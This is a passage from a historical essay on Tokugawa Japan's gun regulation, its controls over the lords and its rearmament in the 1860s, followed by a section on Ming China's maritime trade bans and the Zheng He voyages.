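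The best evidence comes from Sakai, where one family of gunsmiths, the Inoue, left more than 20,000 documents. Yabuta (藪田, 2023), in *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶*, combines them with the city's records to track gun orders from 1652 to the 1860s, with a gap of about fifty years. The early figures are consistent with Perrin's account. By the 1690s Sakai was receiving fewer than 500 orders a year for 70 to 100 gunsmiths, or about five to seven guns each, which Yabuta says fits the title of Perrin's book. In the first half of the eighteenth century the gunsmiths survived mainly by repairing old guns.

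Business then recovered. The Inoue workshop took orders for about 30 new guns in 1752 and more than 200 a year by the early 1840s. In 1842 the 19 gunsmiths of Sakai were supplying 239 lords, and in the early 1860s they had orders for more than 1,500 guns. Sakai was only one town, but a government phasing out guns is unlikely to have let its gunsmiths supply so many lords.

The rules Yabuta found in Sakai are mostly about reporting orders. From 1696, a gunsmith who received an order for a gun firing balls of about 38 grams or more had to tell the magistrate at once, and report orders for smaller guns every month. In *宝暦二年「鉄炮御断控」*, Yabuta (藪田, 2024) also published the register the Inoue workshop began in 1752. For each order, it lists the ball size, the barrel length and the name of the customer, who might be a lord's retainer or a peasant from a particular village. Yabuta thinks the shogunate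 was using the gunsmiths to keep watch on the lords.

An incident in 1743 supports this reading. The shogunate's chief official in Osaka heard that the lord of Himeji had ordered 800 new guns from two Sakai gunsmiths, and the authorities summoned both men for questioning. In fact, they had agreed to repair 250 old ones. From then on, gunsmiths had to submit a written statement for any order of 50 guns or more. A lord could hide guns in his castle, but not easily from the people who made and repaired them, so monitoring gunsmiths was a convenient way for the government to get early warning of a rebellion.

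The shogunate restricted whom the gunsmiths could supply. Those in Sakai had to petition for years before getting permission in 1746 to make guns for peasants and hunters, and by then unsupervised local makers had taken much of that trade. That loss helps explain why official status did not make the Sakai gunsmiths rich. They also tried to limit competition among themselves. Their guild's rules of 1758 required each gunsmith to respect the others' established dealings with lords, and by 1842 five of the 19 firms supplied nearly all the lords on the town's books.

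### Why lords and peasants did not shoot at each other

The largest peasant uprising of the period began in 1637, the year to which Perrin dated Japan's abandonment of guns. An estimated 14,000 peasants rebelled against their lords in the south-western domains of Shimabara and Karatsu. They had guns and shot well, probably because they hunted every day. Enomoto suggests this is one reason a government force of about 120,000 with cannon struggled to defeat them. The army finally killed most of the rebels and their families, about 37,000 people.

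The lord of Karatsu then confiscated 324 guns and 1,450 swords and short swords from the remaining rebels in his domain. He lost his position for failing to prevent the uprising. The central government appointed a successor, Yamazaki Ieharu, who gave the weapons back as soon as he took office in 1639, presumably because the survivors still needed guns to keep boar and deer off their fields. A regime trying to get rid of guns would not have returned them to people who had just used them against it.

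Apart from this war, lords and peasants very rarely fired on each other. Peasants protested fairly often, usually to get their taxes reduced, and sometimes brought guns, but they fired them as signals and did not aim at anyone. Lords did not shoot at protesters either. Fujiki and Takei infer from this that the two sides had an informal agreement.

Fear of punishment alone could explain the peasants' restraint, but it explains less of the lords' restraint. By the middle of the eighteenth century, the shogunate had generally forbidden lords to use guns against peasants unless the peasants used guns first. Fujiki and Takei think lords also held back because a lord who shot his own villagers would lose his legitimacy among them. As long as nobody fired, a protest could remain a negotiation. Lords bargained with villagers who had guns, which does not fit Kopel's picture of a dictatorship ruling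 a disarmed people. The shogunate was still harsh, however, and threatened to wipe out whole villages for feuding.

Licensing had prevented gun violence in villages only while people felt safe enough to treat guns as tools. That arrangement broke down in the nineteenth century. As more people lost their land, villagers and officials came to fear armed gangs of landless commoners and masterless samurai. At first the authorities forbade peasants to practise shooting. Howell finds that from the 1840s guns, which villagers had long regarded as farm equipment, became weapons again. In the 1860s the authorities recruited peasants who could shoot, and SamuraiWiki reports that squads of them helped put down a samurai uprising in 1864 and a peasant uprising in 1866. Hiroshima domain, which had restricted peasants' guns for most of the period, encouraged them to arm themselves in 1863 and 1864.

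### What remains of Perrin's argument

Perrin's story is weakest in its claim that samurai despised guns. Warriors studied marksmanship as a martial art, like archery or swordsmanship, and eight schools of gunnery produced 72 scrolls on it between 1608 and 1621. Shoguns hunted with guns, and from 1620 their New Year ceremonies included a ritual salvo. Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun law to the Allied occupation after 1945 rather than to an old national distaste for firearms. In this account, the occupying forces made a reluctant Japanese government disarm its citizens.

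Perrin was right that gunmaking in Sakai shrank badly in the seventeenth century and that the design of Japanese guns changed very little. The Japanese had known about flintlocks since 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun Yoshimune in 1721. But flintlocks, which strike a spark and need no burning cord, remained gifts and curiosities, and gunsmiths went on making matchlocks.

Galindo García blames regulation for much of this, since gunsmiths who needed approval for their work had little reason to experiment. Peace is at least as good an explanation. Farmers who used guns to scare off boars did not need better ones, and lords who were not at war could keep repairing the guns they had. That would fit Milner and Solstad's finding that technology spreads faster when states compete more strongly.

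The Sakai records offer a rough test of the two explanations, because gunsmiths had to report their orders throughout. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, the shogunate began to encourage military training, and Russian expansion made coastal defence urgent. Orders in Sakai rose while the reporting rules were still in force, and by the 1840s customers wanted much bigger guns, some firing balls ten times the weight that required an immediate report. So the rules did not stop lords from buying more and heavier guns once they saw a reason to. But these were still matchlocks, and orders for them collapsed after 1865 as Western rifles replaced them.

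## How the Tokugawa shogunate kept its power and lost it

The lords who ordered guns from Sakai had their own soldiers, yet none went to war with the shogunate between 1615 and the 1860s. The shogunate controlled them mainly through rules about where they lived, what they built and whom they traded with. Its gun rules explain little of this peace, since the strictest applied to villagers.

### Who held power

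The Tokugawa family won a civil war in 1600 and destroyed its last serious rivals at Osaka castle in 1615. The family and its direct vassals held about a quarter of Japan's farmland, measured by yield, and nearly 300 lords held most of the rest. Each lord collected taxes, judged crimes and kept an army within his domain. The shogunate usually left him alone if he obeyed in public and kept any disorder hidden. Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, calls the arrangement a "carefully managed federation of states".

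Lords had a firmer hold on their warriors than the shogun had on the lords. Most warriors now lived in their lord's castle town, on a stipend he could stop paying, instead of on their own estates. Warriors ranked above commoners by law, although they made up only about 6% of the population. In the sixteenth century an ambitious villager could become a soldier and rise, because lords at war needed men. Morillo points out that this mobility ended under the Tokugawa, when social classes became legal castes. Commoners could no longer gain power by becoming soldiers, even where they kept their guns.

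### Hostages, castles, ships and trade

Under alternate residence (*sankin kōtai*), most lords had to spend every other year in Edo, and their wives and heirs had to live there permanently. Lords already visited the shogun by custom, but the shogunate described the duty in detail in the 1635 version of its code for warriors, according to Samurai Archives' *Buke Shohatto*. A lord who rebelled would leave his family in the shogunate's hands. Guards on the main roads looked for guns going into Edo and women leaving it, since a lord who smuggled his wife home might be preparing for war.

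The first version of the code, from 1615, forbade lords to build new castles and made them report repairs to old ones. It also gave the shogunate the right to approve lords' marriages, which families had used to seal alliances during the civil wars, as EBSCO's *Promulgation of the Buke Shohatto and Kinchū Narabini Kuge Shohatto* explains. A lord who broke the rules could lose some or all of his land or have to move to another province. Tabi Samurai Japan's *Samurai laws (1/2)* gives the example of Fukushima Masanori, whose lands around Hiroshima were worth about 500,000 koku a year (a koku was about 150 kilograms of rice, enough to feed one person for a year). Fukushima repaired his flood-damaged castle without proper permission, and in 1619 the shogunate took Hiroshima from him and left him with less than a tenth as much land.

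Butler says in *Laws Governing Military Households* that the shogunate meant to enforce only a few of the 13 articles in the 1615 code as it would a law against murder or burglary. It used others to urge warriors to study and live frugally.

Tabi Samurai Japan's *Samurai laws (2/2)* traces the limit on ships, which the shogunate first imposed on western lords in 1609. In 1635 the shogunate forbade all lords to have ships that could carry more than 500 koku, about 75 tonnes of rice. Three years later it exempted merchant ships, so it was evidently concerned about navies.

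Foreign trade was the other possible source of independent strength for the lords. In the 1630s the shogunate forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese. After that the Dutch and Chinese could trade only at Nagasaki, which the shogunate governed directly. The shogunate also let the lords of three domains trade with neighboring peoples: Tsushima with Korea, Matsumae with the Ainu people of the north, and Satsuma with the Ryukyu kingdom, now Okinawa. Japan thus remained partly open, but most lords had no lawful access to foreign profits or arms. Exempting Satsuma was dangerous because it had fought against the Tokugawa in 1600.

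### Which rules did most to prevent revolt

Morillo's research gives a reason to look at government before weapons. Some historians of Europe have argued that guns created strong states because governments had to become more efficient to pay for the larger armies and more elaborate fortresses that guns made necessary. Guns and states developed together in Europe over centuries, so it is hard to tell which caused the other. In Japan, good guns arrived suddenly, in 1543 by the usual account. If guns made governments strong, strong governments should appear there only after that date.

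Morillo finds that Japanese lords built disciplined infantry armies before guns were common. By 1491 Hōjō Sōun, a lord in eastern Japan, was keeping conquered land under his direct control and using the income to pay soldiers and officials. Another lord's house rules, from about 1481, advised against buying a sword for 10,000 coins when the same money would buy spears for 100 men. By 1559 the Hōjō family had an army of about 10,000, when guns were still rare even in the forces of Oda Nobunaga, the warlord who led their adoption. Lords who already commanded disciplined foot soldiers could simply give some of them guns.

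Morillo concedes that reliable army sizes are scarce for the decades after 1477. His figure for the Hōjō army dates from after 1543, though probably too early for guns to have made much difference. He also relies on Perrin's book for parts of the history of firearms, while criticising its neglect of politics. But his argument about Japan is persuasive, and it suggests that the Tokugawa gained their position by winning wars and governing effectively, well before they restricted guns.

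The dates of the gun rules support this. The shogunate extended gun licensing to villagers nationwide only in the 1680s, about seventy years after the last war against a rival lord. It never disarmed the lords, and Morillo argues that they stopped developing new ways of fighting because they had stopped competing in war.

Hostages, confiscation and the rules on marriage and castles probably did more to keep the shogunate in power, because they made it hard for lords to join forces. A lord who rebelled alone would face the shogunate's troops and those of the other lords, who would risk their families and land by helping him. The shogunate's power over any one lord therefore depended heavily on the obedience of the rest.

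In 1862 the shogunate relaxed alternate residence to 100 days every three years and let the lords' hostage families go home. When it tried to restore the old system two years later, many lords ignored the order, and by 1866 it had lost a war against one of them. Releasing the hostages may have loosened its control over the lords, but the shogunate was already weak and needed their support when it relaxed the rule, so its weakness may explain both the relaxation and the revolt.

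### What the peace cost and what it brought

Alternate residence was expensive. Under rules of 1721, a lord with 200,000 koku could travel with up to 20 mounted warriors, 130 on foot and 300 attendants. The shogunate set such limits because lords competed to look impressive. Travel and the households in Edo commonly took half or more of a domain's spending. Much of this money went to innkeepers, porters, builders and merchants, so for the country as a whole it was partly a transfer rather than a loss. The spending also helped Edo grow to about a million people. It benefited the shogunate by leaving lords less money for soldiers.

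In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (2005), the economists Bernhofen and Brown estimated the cost of forgone trade by comparing Japanese prices before the ports opened with the goods Japan bought and sold afterwards. They concluded that trade in the early 1850s would have been worth at most 8% to 9% of national income. This estimate covers only the gain from exchanging goods at better prices, not what Japan might have learned from two centuries of closer contact with foreigners, which could well have been worth more.

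The restrictions had these drawbacks, but Japan had very little war from 1638 until the 1860s. *Japan and the Great Divergence* (Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues, 2019) estimates that income per person stayed about level in the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, while the population grew quickly, and that income per person rose slowly from 1721 onwards. Japan remained poorer than Britain and grew more slowly. Famines still killed hundreds of thousands of people in the 1780s and again in the 1830s. But the restrictions did not prevent growth, and the economy might have done worse if the fighting of the sixteenth century had continued.

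The military consequences became obvious in 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships. Lebedová writes in *The Opening of Japan* that the shogunate had kept foreigners out without having the means to repel them if they came in force. Its soldiers still relied on matchlocks, of which Japan had about 200,000, according to Romanchev's *Guns for the Samurai* (2024). Many samurai preferred them to flintlocks because the blow of the flint spoiled their aim.

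Some officials had seen the danger earlier. Britain's victories over China in the Opium War alarmed Takashima Shūhan, a wealthy official in Nagasaki. He bought muskets and cannon through the Dutch, trained about 300 men to use them, and held a demonstration near Edo in 1841. The shogunate bought his weapons but arrested him the next year for exceeding his authority. After Perry came, it pardoned him and made him an instructor. The reversal fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of rulers who stop blocking a technology when they fear invasion.

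### How the domains rearmed

The shogunate lifted its limit on large ships within months of Perry's first visit, because it now wanted the lords to help defend the coast. It also began producing Western-style muskets. The historian Toru Hoya reports that the shogunate planned to make 10,000 in 1855 and that contracted gunnery teachers had made 8,000 by 1861. Foreign merchants also sold guns, and in 1855 an American ship brought 10,000 flintlocks at $5 each.

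In its 1858 commercial treaty with the United States, the shogunate agreed that Japanese people of all classes could trade with Americans without officials taking part, as the text in *Directory and Chronicle 1869* shows. Arms were an exception, and Romanchev says the shogunate had full control over their sale. But in 1859 one of its senior councillors gave permission to buy them in the open ports. The shogunate tried to regain control in 1863, when it was fighting radicals who wanted to expel the foreigners. By then Satsuma had used its connection with Ryukyu to look for arms, and SamuraiWiki records a deal in 1858 for a French warship and some small arms.

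The best guns on the market were also changing quickly. Older rifles were accurate but slow to load, because a soldier had to force the bullet down the grooved barrel. The Minié bullet, invented in France in the late 1840s, was slightly narrower than the barrel, so it slid in easily. Its hollow base expanded when the gun fired and gripped the grooves. Hoya cites a test in which 20 people fired ten shots each at a large target. At 100 yards they hit it 149 times with muskets and 189 times with Minié rifles. At 400 yards the counts were 9 and 105.

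After the American Civil War ended in 1865, surplus rifles reached Japan through Hong Kong and Shanghai. Old Tokyo's *Monument to Hamasaki Taheiji, Ibusuki, c. 1930* quotes the historian Izumi Haraguchi, who argues that the war had also raised cotton prices, giving Satsuma money for weapons, and that Satsuma profited by reselling guns to other domains.

Romanchev's figures for Nagasaki, Yokohama and Kobe-Osaka add up to the following yearly imports. The 1866 total includes an estimate because a fire destroyed Yokohama's records.

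| Year | Small arms imported |
|---|---|
| 1863 | 5,817 |
| 1864 | 11,568 |
| 1865 | 82,693 |
| 1866 | about 74,600 |
| 1867 | 167,700 |
| 1868 | 156,835 |
| 1869 | 107,776 |

The ten richest domains got three quarters of the guns. They could put them to use quickly because the Tokugawa settlement had left them with their own treasuries, officials and soldiers. They also did not depend entirely on foreigners for weapons. The Pitt Rivers Museum has a carbine from 1865 that gunsmiths in the Tosa domain made to a modern design, which loads from the back of the barrel instead of the muzzle.

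Hoya's list of Satsuma's purchases at Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868 shows why the trade was hard to control. Satsuma had permission to buy 10,000 rifles and bought 6,598, in lots of 20 to 680, from at least a dozen sellers. In late 1867 it paid 12.5 gold coins each for 680 British short Enfield rifles. *The Global Weapons Trade and the Meiji Restoration* (Hellyer and Fuess, 2020) likewise describes a broad network of merchants, some of whom supplied several sides, and rejects the usual picture of a few adventurers. The shogunate could not have closed the trade by winning over a single supplier, because buyers could turn to others.

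### The defeat of 1866

Chōshū, a domain at the western end of Japan's main island, was the first to beat the shogunate. In 1863 it fired on foreign ships in the Straits of Shimonoseki, and the next year a British, French, Dutch and American fleet destroyed its shore batteries. An American diplomat reported in a dispatch published by the US State Department that Chōshū's humiliation had strengthened the shogunate, which seemed reasonable at the time. But the ease of the foreign victory also made several of Chōshū's future leaders rethink their hostility to the West, and they moved closer to Britain, according to the University of Texas' *Foreign Troops occupy Chōshū shore batteries*.

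Chōshū could not openly buy arms while the shogunate was preparing to punish it, so it bought them through Satsuma. Romanchev puts the deliveries at 4,300 Minié rifles and about 3,000 older muskets. Sakamoto Ryōma, a samurai from Tosa, acted as go-between for the two domains, which had recently been enemies and now formed an alliance.

The shogunate attacked Chōshū in the summer of 1866 and had to rely on other lords for much of its army. Satsuma refused to take part, and many domains made only half-hearted efforts, according to Akarinohon's *Second Chōshū expedition*. One of the shogunate's commanders complained that lords had sent too few men, most of them peasants. He was also short of rice and money. Most of his side had old-fashioned muskets, while even Chōshū's peasant soldiers had modern rifles, according to a history excerpted by Far Outliers (2018).

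Hoya quotes a samurai from the Kaga domain who watched Chōshū's riflemen fight at Kokura. They carried no spears, and they ran forward together, scattered for cover and showed their faces only when they fired or crawled ahead. Their skill suggests that training mattered as well as equipment. Historians still disagree about why Chōshū in particular became so strong, and O'Reilly (2016), in *Chōshū*, complains that one book by Albert Craig has dominated that debate for fifty years.

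The new shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, negotiated a ceasefire, but the shogunate had lost its authority over the lords. Taguchi's *Political Influence of the War between the Choshu Clan and the Tokugawa* reports that Matsuyama, a domain that had sent troops to fight for the shogunate, had to apologise to Chōshū.

### The civil war of 1868

Over 70% of the guns in the table arrived in 1867 or later, after Chōshū had won. The lords and the shogunate were both arming for a war they now expected. The shogunate ordered 40,000 advanced Chassepot rifles from France but received no more than 3,000. By Romanchev's account, the Tokugawa still had about 75,000 modern guns, more than anybody else, while Satsuma, Chōshū and their closest allies had up to 60,000.

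Yoshinobu handed political power to the emperor in late 1867, hoping to preserve his family and secure it a place in the new government. Satsuma and Chōshū then obtained a decree abolishing the house of Tokugawa, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Boshin War*. In January 1868, Yoshinobu sent an army towards Kyoto, where the emperor lived. It lost at Toba-Fushimi, just south of the city, despite having twice as many breech-loading guns as its opponents. Edo surrendered that spring, and the last Tokugawa loyalists gave up at Hakodate in the far north in 1869.

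Better guns were therefore not enough. The domain of Aizu held out in 1868 with only 2,845 guns, and Romanchev thinks a well-organised shogunal army could have fought the new government on equal terms. This agrees with Morillo's view that what people can do with their weapons depends on how they are governed.

The shogunate itself lifted the ship limit in 1853, allowed arms purchases in 1859 and relaxed alternate residence in 1862, mostly because it feared foreign attack and could not prepare for one without the lords. It still governed the country after all three decisions. It fell later because lords stopped obeying it and one of them then defeated it. Imported rifles made that defeat much easier, but keeping the arms ban might only have delayed it, since Chōshū bought its rifles in defiance of the shogunate and Tosa could make its own.

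### Who ruled afterwards

Samurai from Satsuma and Chōshū dominated the new government, which ruled in the name of the young Emperor Meiji. In 1871 they abolished the domains, including their own, and the government collected 370,402 firearms from them, about four fifths of them muzzle-loading rifles. Two years later it introduced conscription. Hoya shows that the shogunate had already started recruiting commoners from its own lands in 1862, and Jaundrill (2016), in *Samurai to Soldier*, argues that the conscript army was the culmination of such earlier reforms.

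The samurai lost their special status as soldiers, and in 1876 the government abolished their stipends. Unlike the Tokugawa, Japan's new rulers had a national army and could tax the whole country directly.

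## Reserving foreign trade to the state: the Ming maritime bans

China's Ming dynasty (1368–1644) controlled foreign trade more strictly than the Tokugawa shogunate did, and began doing so more than 250 years earlier. Hongwu, the first Ming emperor, banned private overseas trade and exempted no lords or merchants. The ban remained law until 1567, but officials enforced it very unevenly, and different people profited from it at different times.

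### What the orders forbade

The Ming maritime ban was a series of orders, though people often describe it as a single edict. *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* (2019) quotes Hongwu as proclaiming in December 1371 that "not a single plank is allowed out to sea". The earliest order in the court's records is more plainly worded. Siu (2022), in *Maritime Exclusion Policy in Ming China and Chosŏn Korea, 1368-1450*, translates it as an instruction to the commander in Zhejiang, a province south of the Yangzi's mouth, to "continue prohibiting" coastal residents from sailing privately. A second order that month forbade contact with foreign states. Over the next two centuries the court issued at least 61 orders repeating or refining the ban, about one every three years, which suggests that many people were ignoring it. The ban's Chinese name, *haijin*, came into use only in 1521, 150 years after the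 1371 orders.

The orders covered much more than trade. The dynasty's law code forbade people to export weapons, horses, farm cattle, coins or silk, and Hongwu added gold and silver in 1390. From 1384 to 1437, people on the coast could not fish at sea. In 1394 Hongwu forbade private individuals to sell or use foreign goods, though they could do so for most of the dynasty. In 1404 his son, the Yongle emperor, forbade people to build or own sea-going ships privately.

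Some of the rules kept military technology from foreigners. In 1387 Hongwu forbade visiting envoys to take Chinese steel home, and Siu argues that the court also wanted to keep its neighbours from learning how to make gunpowder weapons.

Under the law code, anyone who went abroad and leaked information to foreigners faced death. An edict in *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay*, probably the one Siu dates to 1459, threatened the most extreme punishment for people who built ocean-going ships and military service on the frontier for their families. The code permitted coastal shipping, but the court did not confirm this for Fujian province until 1452 or for Zhejiang until 1472.

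### Why Hongwu closed the coast

Hongwu had good reason to take private ships seriously, because he had won the empire partly with ships. Miller's *Fir and Empire* describes how Hongwu's river fleet of about a thousand vessels defeated a rival's fleet of perhaps twice that size in 1363. Another warlord, Fang Guozhen, had controlled most of coastal Zhejiang with a thousand ships of his own. Fang surrendered in 1367, and Hongwu used Fang's fleet to conquer the south-east coast. A few years later, the first recorded order against private sailing went to Zhejiang.

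Zurndorfer (2023), in *Human Trafficking and Piracy in Early Modern East Asia*, gives several motives for the ban, including Hongwu's fear of Fang's remaining followers. Raiders from Japan were stealing grain on the coast and kidnapping people to sell as slaves. Hongwu came from an inland region, distrusted foreigners and wanted to restore the self-sufficient villages that early Confucian thinkers had imagined. He was also introducing paper money that nobody could exchange for metal, and probably wanted to stop coins, gold and silver from leaving the country.

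Most historians conclude that the court gave up trade for security or ideology. Siu disagrees, arguing that it also wanted the profits of trade for itself. The historian Angela Schottenhammer, whose work Siu discusses, similarly calls the policy a measure against private profit rather than against foreign trade. Hongwu kept official trade going while he banned private trade, which suggests he did not simply despise commerce. However, the most striking profit figures come from his son's reign, and a monopoly can be lucrative even if its founder had other reasons for creating it. Security seems the best explanation for the first orders, and revenue may explain more about why later emperors kept them.

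### Trading through tribute

Foreigners could still trade lawfully with China if their ruler sent an embassy. The envoys brought the emperor exotic goods as tribute, acknowledging his superior rank, and he gave them gifts in return. They could also trade at an assigned port. Missions from Southeast Asia went to Guangzhou, those from the Ryukyu kingdom to Quanzhou, and those from Japan and Korea to Ningbo. At each port a maritime trade office (*shibosi*) taxed the cargo. Eunuchs who served the imperial household supervised these offices.

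Officials then bought whatever the court wanted, at prices they set. The foreign merchants could sell the rest to Chinese merchants, but only through government-appointed brokers, who collected duties on the sales.

Nearly everyone involved had something to gain. The emperor received luxuries and a public display of his rank, and the court could buy below the market price. The brokers earned rents from their licences, since no sale was lawful without them. Foreign rulers gained because merchants had to travel with an embassy, and only a ruler could send one.

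The eunuchs could profit from deciding whom to admit. In 1523 two rival Japanese missions arrived at Ningbo, each claiming to be the genuine one. According to Ng's *Boundaries and Beyond*, a Chinese man working for one of them bribed the eunuch in charge of the trade office, who took that mission's side. This helped set off a fight between the two groups, and the violence spread to the city. The court responded by refusing further Japanese missions and closing all the maritime trade offices for a time, which shut down the legal trade of several countries.

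The Ryukyu kingdom, a chain of islands between Taiwan and Japan, benefited most from the system for about sixty years. Hongwu accepted it as a tributary in 1372. Japanese raiders were using its harbour at Naha as a base, and he hoped they would find it more profitable to sell goods there than to plunder China. He also needed horses, and sulphur for gunpowder, and Japan had both.

Zurndorfer describes the arrangement as outsourcing. The Ming government gave Ryukyu money to buy Chinese silk, porcelain, coins and medicines, and until 1435 it also supplied ships and sailors. Ryukyu's merchants carried the goods to Southeast Asian ports such as Melaka (Malacca), exchanged them for pepper, ivory and fragrant woods, and delivered these to China as tribute. They also brought Japanese goods from Naha. Only Korea sent more embassies in this period. Raids on the Chinese coast declined, so the policy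 appears to have worked for a while.

Ryukyu was a safe intermediary because a small island kingdom could hardly threaten the throne, while a Chinese merchant family with the same privilege might have built up a fleet and a following at home. Ryukyu also depended on the ban, since Chinese merchants could otherwise have made the same voyages. By the last quarter of the fifteenth century, the Ming government thought Ryukyu's missions too expensive, and merchants from Southeast Asia were taking more of the trade.

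### The state fleets of 1405 to 1433

The Yongle emperor seized the throne from his nephew in 1402 and soon began sending fleets overseas. The eunuch Zheng He led seven expeditions, which reached India and East Africa. The traditional figures are about 250 ships for each voyage, including 40 "treasure ships" roughly 120 metres long, which would be the largest wooden ships ever built. Miller warns that these numbers come partly from a fantasy novel and from histories written centuries later, and that inscriptions from the 1430s suggest fewer and smaller ships. But the fleets were certainly very large, and court records contain orders for 2,868 ships of various kinds during Yongle's reign.

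Siu (2023), in *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings*, argues that the voyages also gave Yongle money he could spend freely. Yongle issued edicts that let the eunuch commanders draw money and goods for the voyages from the central treasuries, which the palace shared with the civil officials. When the fleets returned, eunuchs took charge of the cargo, and officials could not touch it without the emperor's permission. The officials therefore had to find the money for the voyages but received none of the proceeds, which Yongle could use for his new capital at Beijing and his wars.

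Historians usually say the voyages lost money. Siu estimates that the court made a gross profit of 700% to 1,900% when it resold pepper in China, but gross profit normally excludes much of the cost of ships and crews. Miller thinks the shipyards could meet the demand for timber and labour, but that Yongle's projects as a whole caused a fiscal crisis.

The voyages ended after a long quarrel. In 1421 lightning burned down three new palace halls, and Yongle took the fire as a warning from Heaven and invited criticism. Officials attacked the voyages and he suspended them, but he imprisoned some of his critics and ordered another voyage in 1424. He died that year, and his son, who depended on the officials, cancelled the voyage. The next emperor was more like Yongle and sent out the seventh expedition soon after the death of the finance minister who had opposed the voyages for years.

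In 1435 an eight-year-old boy became emperor, and the officials used the opportunity to make it hard for any emperor to resume the voyages. They broke up the seagoing ships or converted them into boats that could not sail the open sea. They cancelled most official production of silk and porcelain, audited the palace and took over the eunuchs' stores of foreign goods. In 1436 they gave the emperor a fixed allowance, separate from public funds and equal to 15% of the empire's tax grain.

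Siu infers the officials' motives from their actions. Other historians put more weight on the cost of the voyages or the Mongol threat in the north, but neither explains as well why the voyages stopped when officials were strong and resumed when the emperor was. If Siu is right, giving up the fleets reduced the emperor's power, because the fleets had been an exemption from the bans that only he enjoyed.

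### Private ships and the two-mast rule

The ban on private sailing was already 34 years old when the first state fleet sailed, though popular accounts tend to merge the ban with the end of the voyages into a single turn away from the sea. Yongle forbade his subjects to own sea-going ships in 1404, a year before he sent out Zheng He, so the state's shipping grew while private shipping was under its strictest rules. In 1431 the emperor who sent the seventh expedition refused to let people in Zhejiang fish at sea. The court allowed fishing again in 1437, two years after officials had begun dismantling the fleet.

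Siu's article concludes that private trade grew because the state had left a gap in the market, and that coastal officials welcomed the merchants who filled it. The court recorded more smuggling cases from the late 1430s. The increase may partly reflect closer attention to smuggling, but a Korean shipwrecked in China later in the century found merchants openly selling foreign goods in the coastal cities.

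The most famous rule about ships is said to have made it a capital crime in 1500 to build one with more than two masts. A 1525 order supposedly had all ocean-going ships destroyed. Siu's thesis traces orders from both years to Ming sources. The 1500 order, found in the dynasty's collected statutes, applied to the whole coast and forbade people to build or own certain vessels, sail abroad in them or trade in foreign goods. Siu sorts such orders by the activity they forbade and has no category for masts.

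The order of 1525 comes from the court's daily records, and Siu lists it as applying to the Fujian ports of Zhangzhou and Quanzhou. *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* makes the much broader claim that the emperor shut down the entire coastline that year. Neither order was a sudden policy change, because private ships had been illegal, at least on paper, since 1404. In 1550 the court prescribed death for anyone who built a large junk and sold it to foreigners, so shipwrights were evidently still building them.

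The government did not apply these limits to itself. In the same year as the Fujian order, the garrison at Nanjing got permission to build an oared warship on a Portuguese model, armed with six Portuguese-style guns.

### Whether the decision cost China its lead

Around 1420 China probably had the strongest navy in the world, and by the nineteenth century European navies could dictate terms to it. Many writers link the two facts, arguing that China gave up ocean voyages just before the Portuguese and Spanish began theirs, and so lost the trade, colonies and knowledge that later made Europe rich.

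After 1978, when their government was opening the economy, Chinese historians took up the question of how much damage the maritime bans had done. Siu's thesis names Pan Junxiang and Lin Xiangrui among those who thought the bans had seriously damaged the coastal economy. Others, including Chen Keyun and Wang Rigen, thought the effect was limited. Li Jinming argued in 1990 that the court's monopoly had harmed the economy, but by 2006 had decided that the ban did little damage to overseas trade.

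The claim is most convincing about the navy. Miller finds that the navy had shrunk to half its former strength or less by the middle of the fifteenth century, and that by the early sixteenth it had trouble even with pirates. Yet when Portuguese ships refused to leave the Guangzhou area in 1521, a Chinese fleet drove them off, and it beat a second Portuguese squadron the following year. The Chinese were fighting close to home against only a few ships, so these victories are weak evidence of how they would have done in the Indian Ocean.

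It is much harder to show that China lost an economic lead. Its economy grew quickly in the sixteenth century, when its merchants were trading widely in defiance of the law. The voyages were also a poor basis for a European-style overseas empire. They mostly followed routes Asian merchants had used for centuries, and there is little reason to think an eighth or ninth expedition would have searched for an unknown continent. Miller calls the comparison with Europe's age of discovery "positively misleading", because China had different resources, enemies and political constraints.

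Kenneth Pomeranz and other historians date Europe's economic lead over the richest parts of China to around 1800, more than 350 years after the last voyage. A decision in 1435 could still have mattered by then, but so could almost everything that happened in between, including the replacement of the Ming by another dynasty. The ban certainly deprived coastal people of lawful work, and the loss of the fleets left China weaker at sea, but the evidence that either one prevented an industrial revolution in China is weak.

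### Who held power, and the Guangzhou duty of 1509

The emperor had full legal authority over foreign trade. Hongwu executed two prime ministers and thousands of officials, and after that officials who interfered in foreign policy were in danger. But he had conquered his rivals before he issued the ban, so the ban can explain only a small part of his power. Later emperors could change the rules at will, but they depended on eunuchs, brokers and coastal officials to apply them, all of whom could keep some of the proceeds.

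Officials in Guangzhou seem to have charged for permission to make voyages that the imperial ban did not allow. Tomé Pires, a Portuguese apothecary who collected information about China in Malacca between 1512 and 1515, wrote that no Chinese could sail to Southeast Asia without a licence from the city's governors, and that they charged more for it than merchants could afford. Pires had not yet been to China and may have misunderstood what he heard.

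Officials in Guangzhou also wanted lawful revenue. By the early sixteenth century the central government's income was falling while its expenses rose, and the provinces had to find money for their own troops. The officials could see foreign goods coming in along the coast untaxed. In 1509, with the support of the province's grand coordinator, a senior civil official, they got permission to relax some limits on private trade and charge a 20% duty on incoming cargoes.

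Merchants could easily afford this. Ng cites an estimate that pepper from Malacca sold in China at a profit of 300%, so a cargo that cost 100 would sell for 400. If officials took 20% of its value in China, the merchant would have 320 left to cover the original 100 and the voyage. Pires also gives 20% as the duty on pepper, with 50% on brazilwood, a source of dye, and 10% on most other goods.

The new policy had opponents from the start. In 1514 an official complained that the foreigners brought only goods nobody needed every day, such as pepper, ivory and tortoiseshell. Unlicensed merchants were trading offshore, where they paid no duty. After the Portuguese arrived in 1517, one of their captains built a fort, refused to pay taxes and bought Chinese children to ship to India. In January 1521 the emperor agreed to forbid all foreign trade except by approved tribute missions.

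The province still needed the money, so in 1529 its new grand coordinator, Lin Fu, asked the court to reopen Guangzhou to the tributary countries. He argued that the duties would help pay for soldiers and administration. He also pointed out that closing Guangzhou had not stopped the trade. Much of it had moved up the coast to Zhangzhou, where the local authorities let smugglers do business openly. The court agreed to reopen Guangzhou but continued to exclude the Portuguese.

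## Smuggling, piracy and the end of the Ming ban

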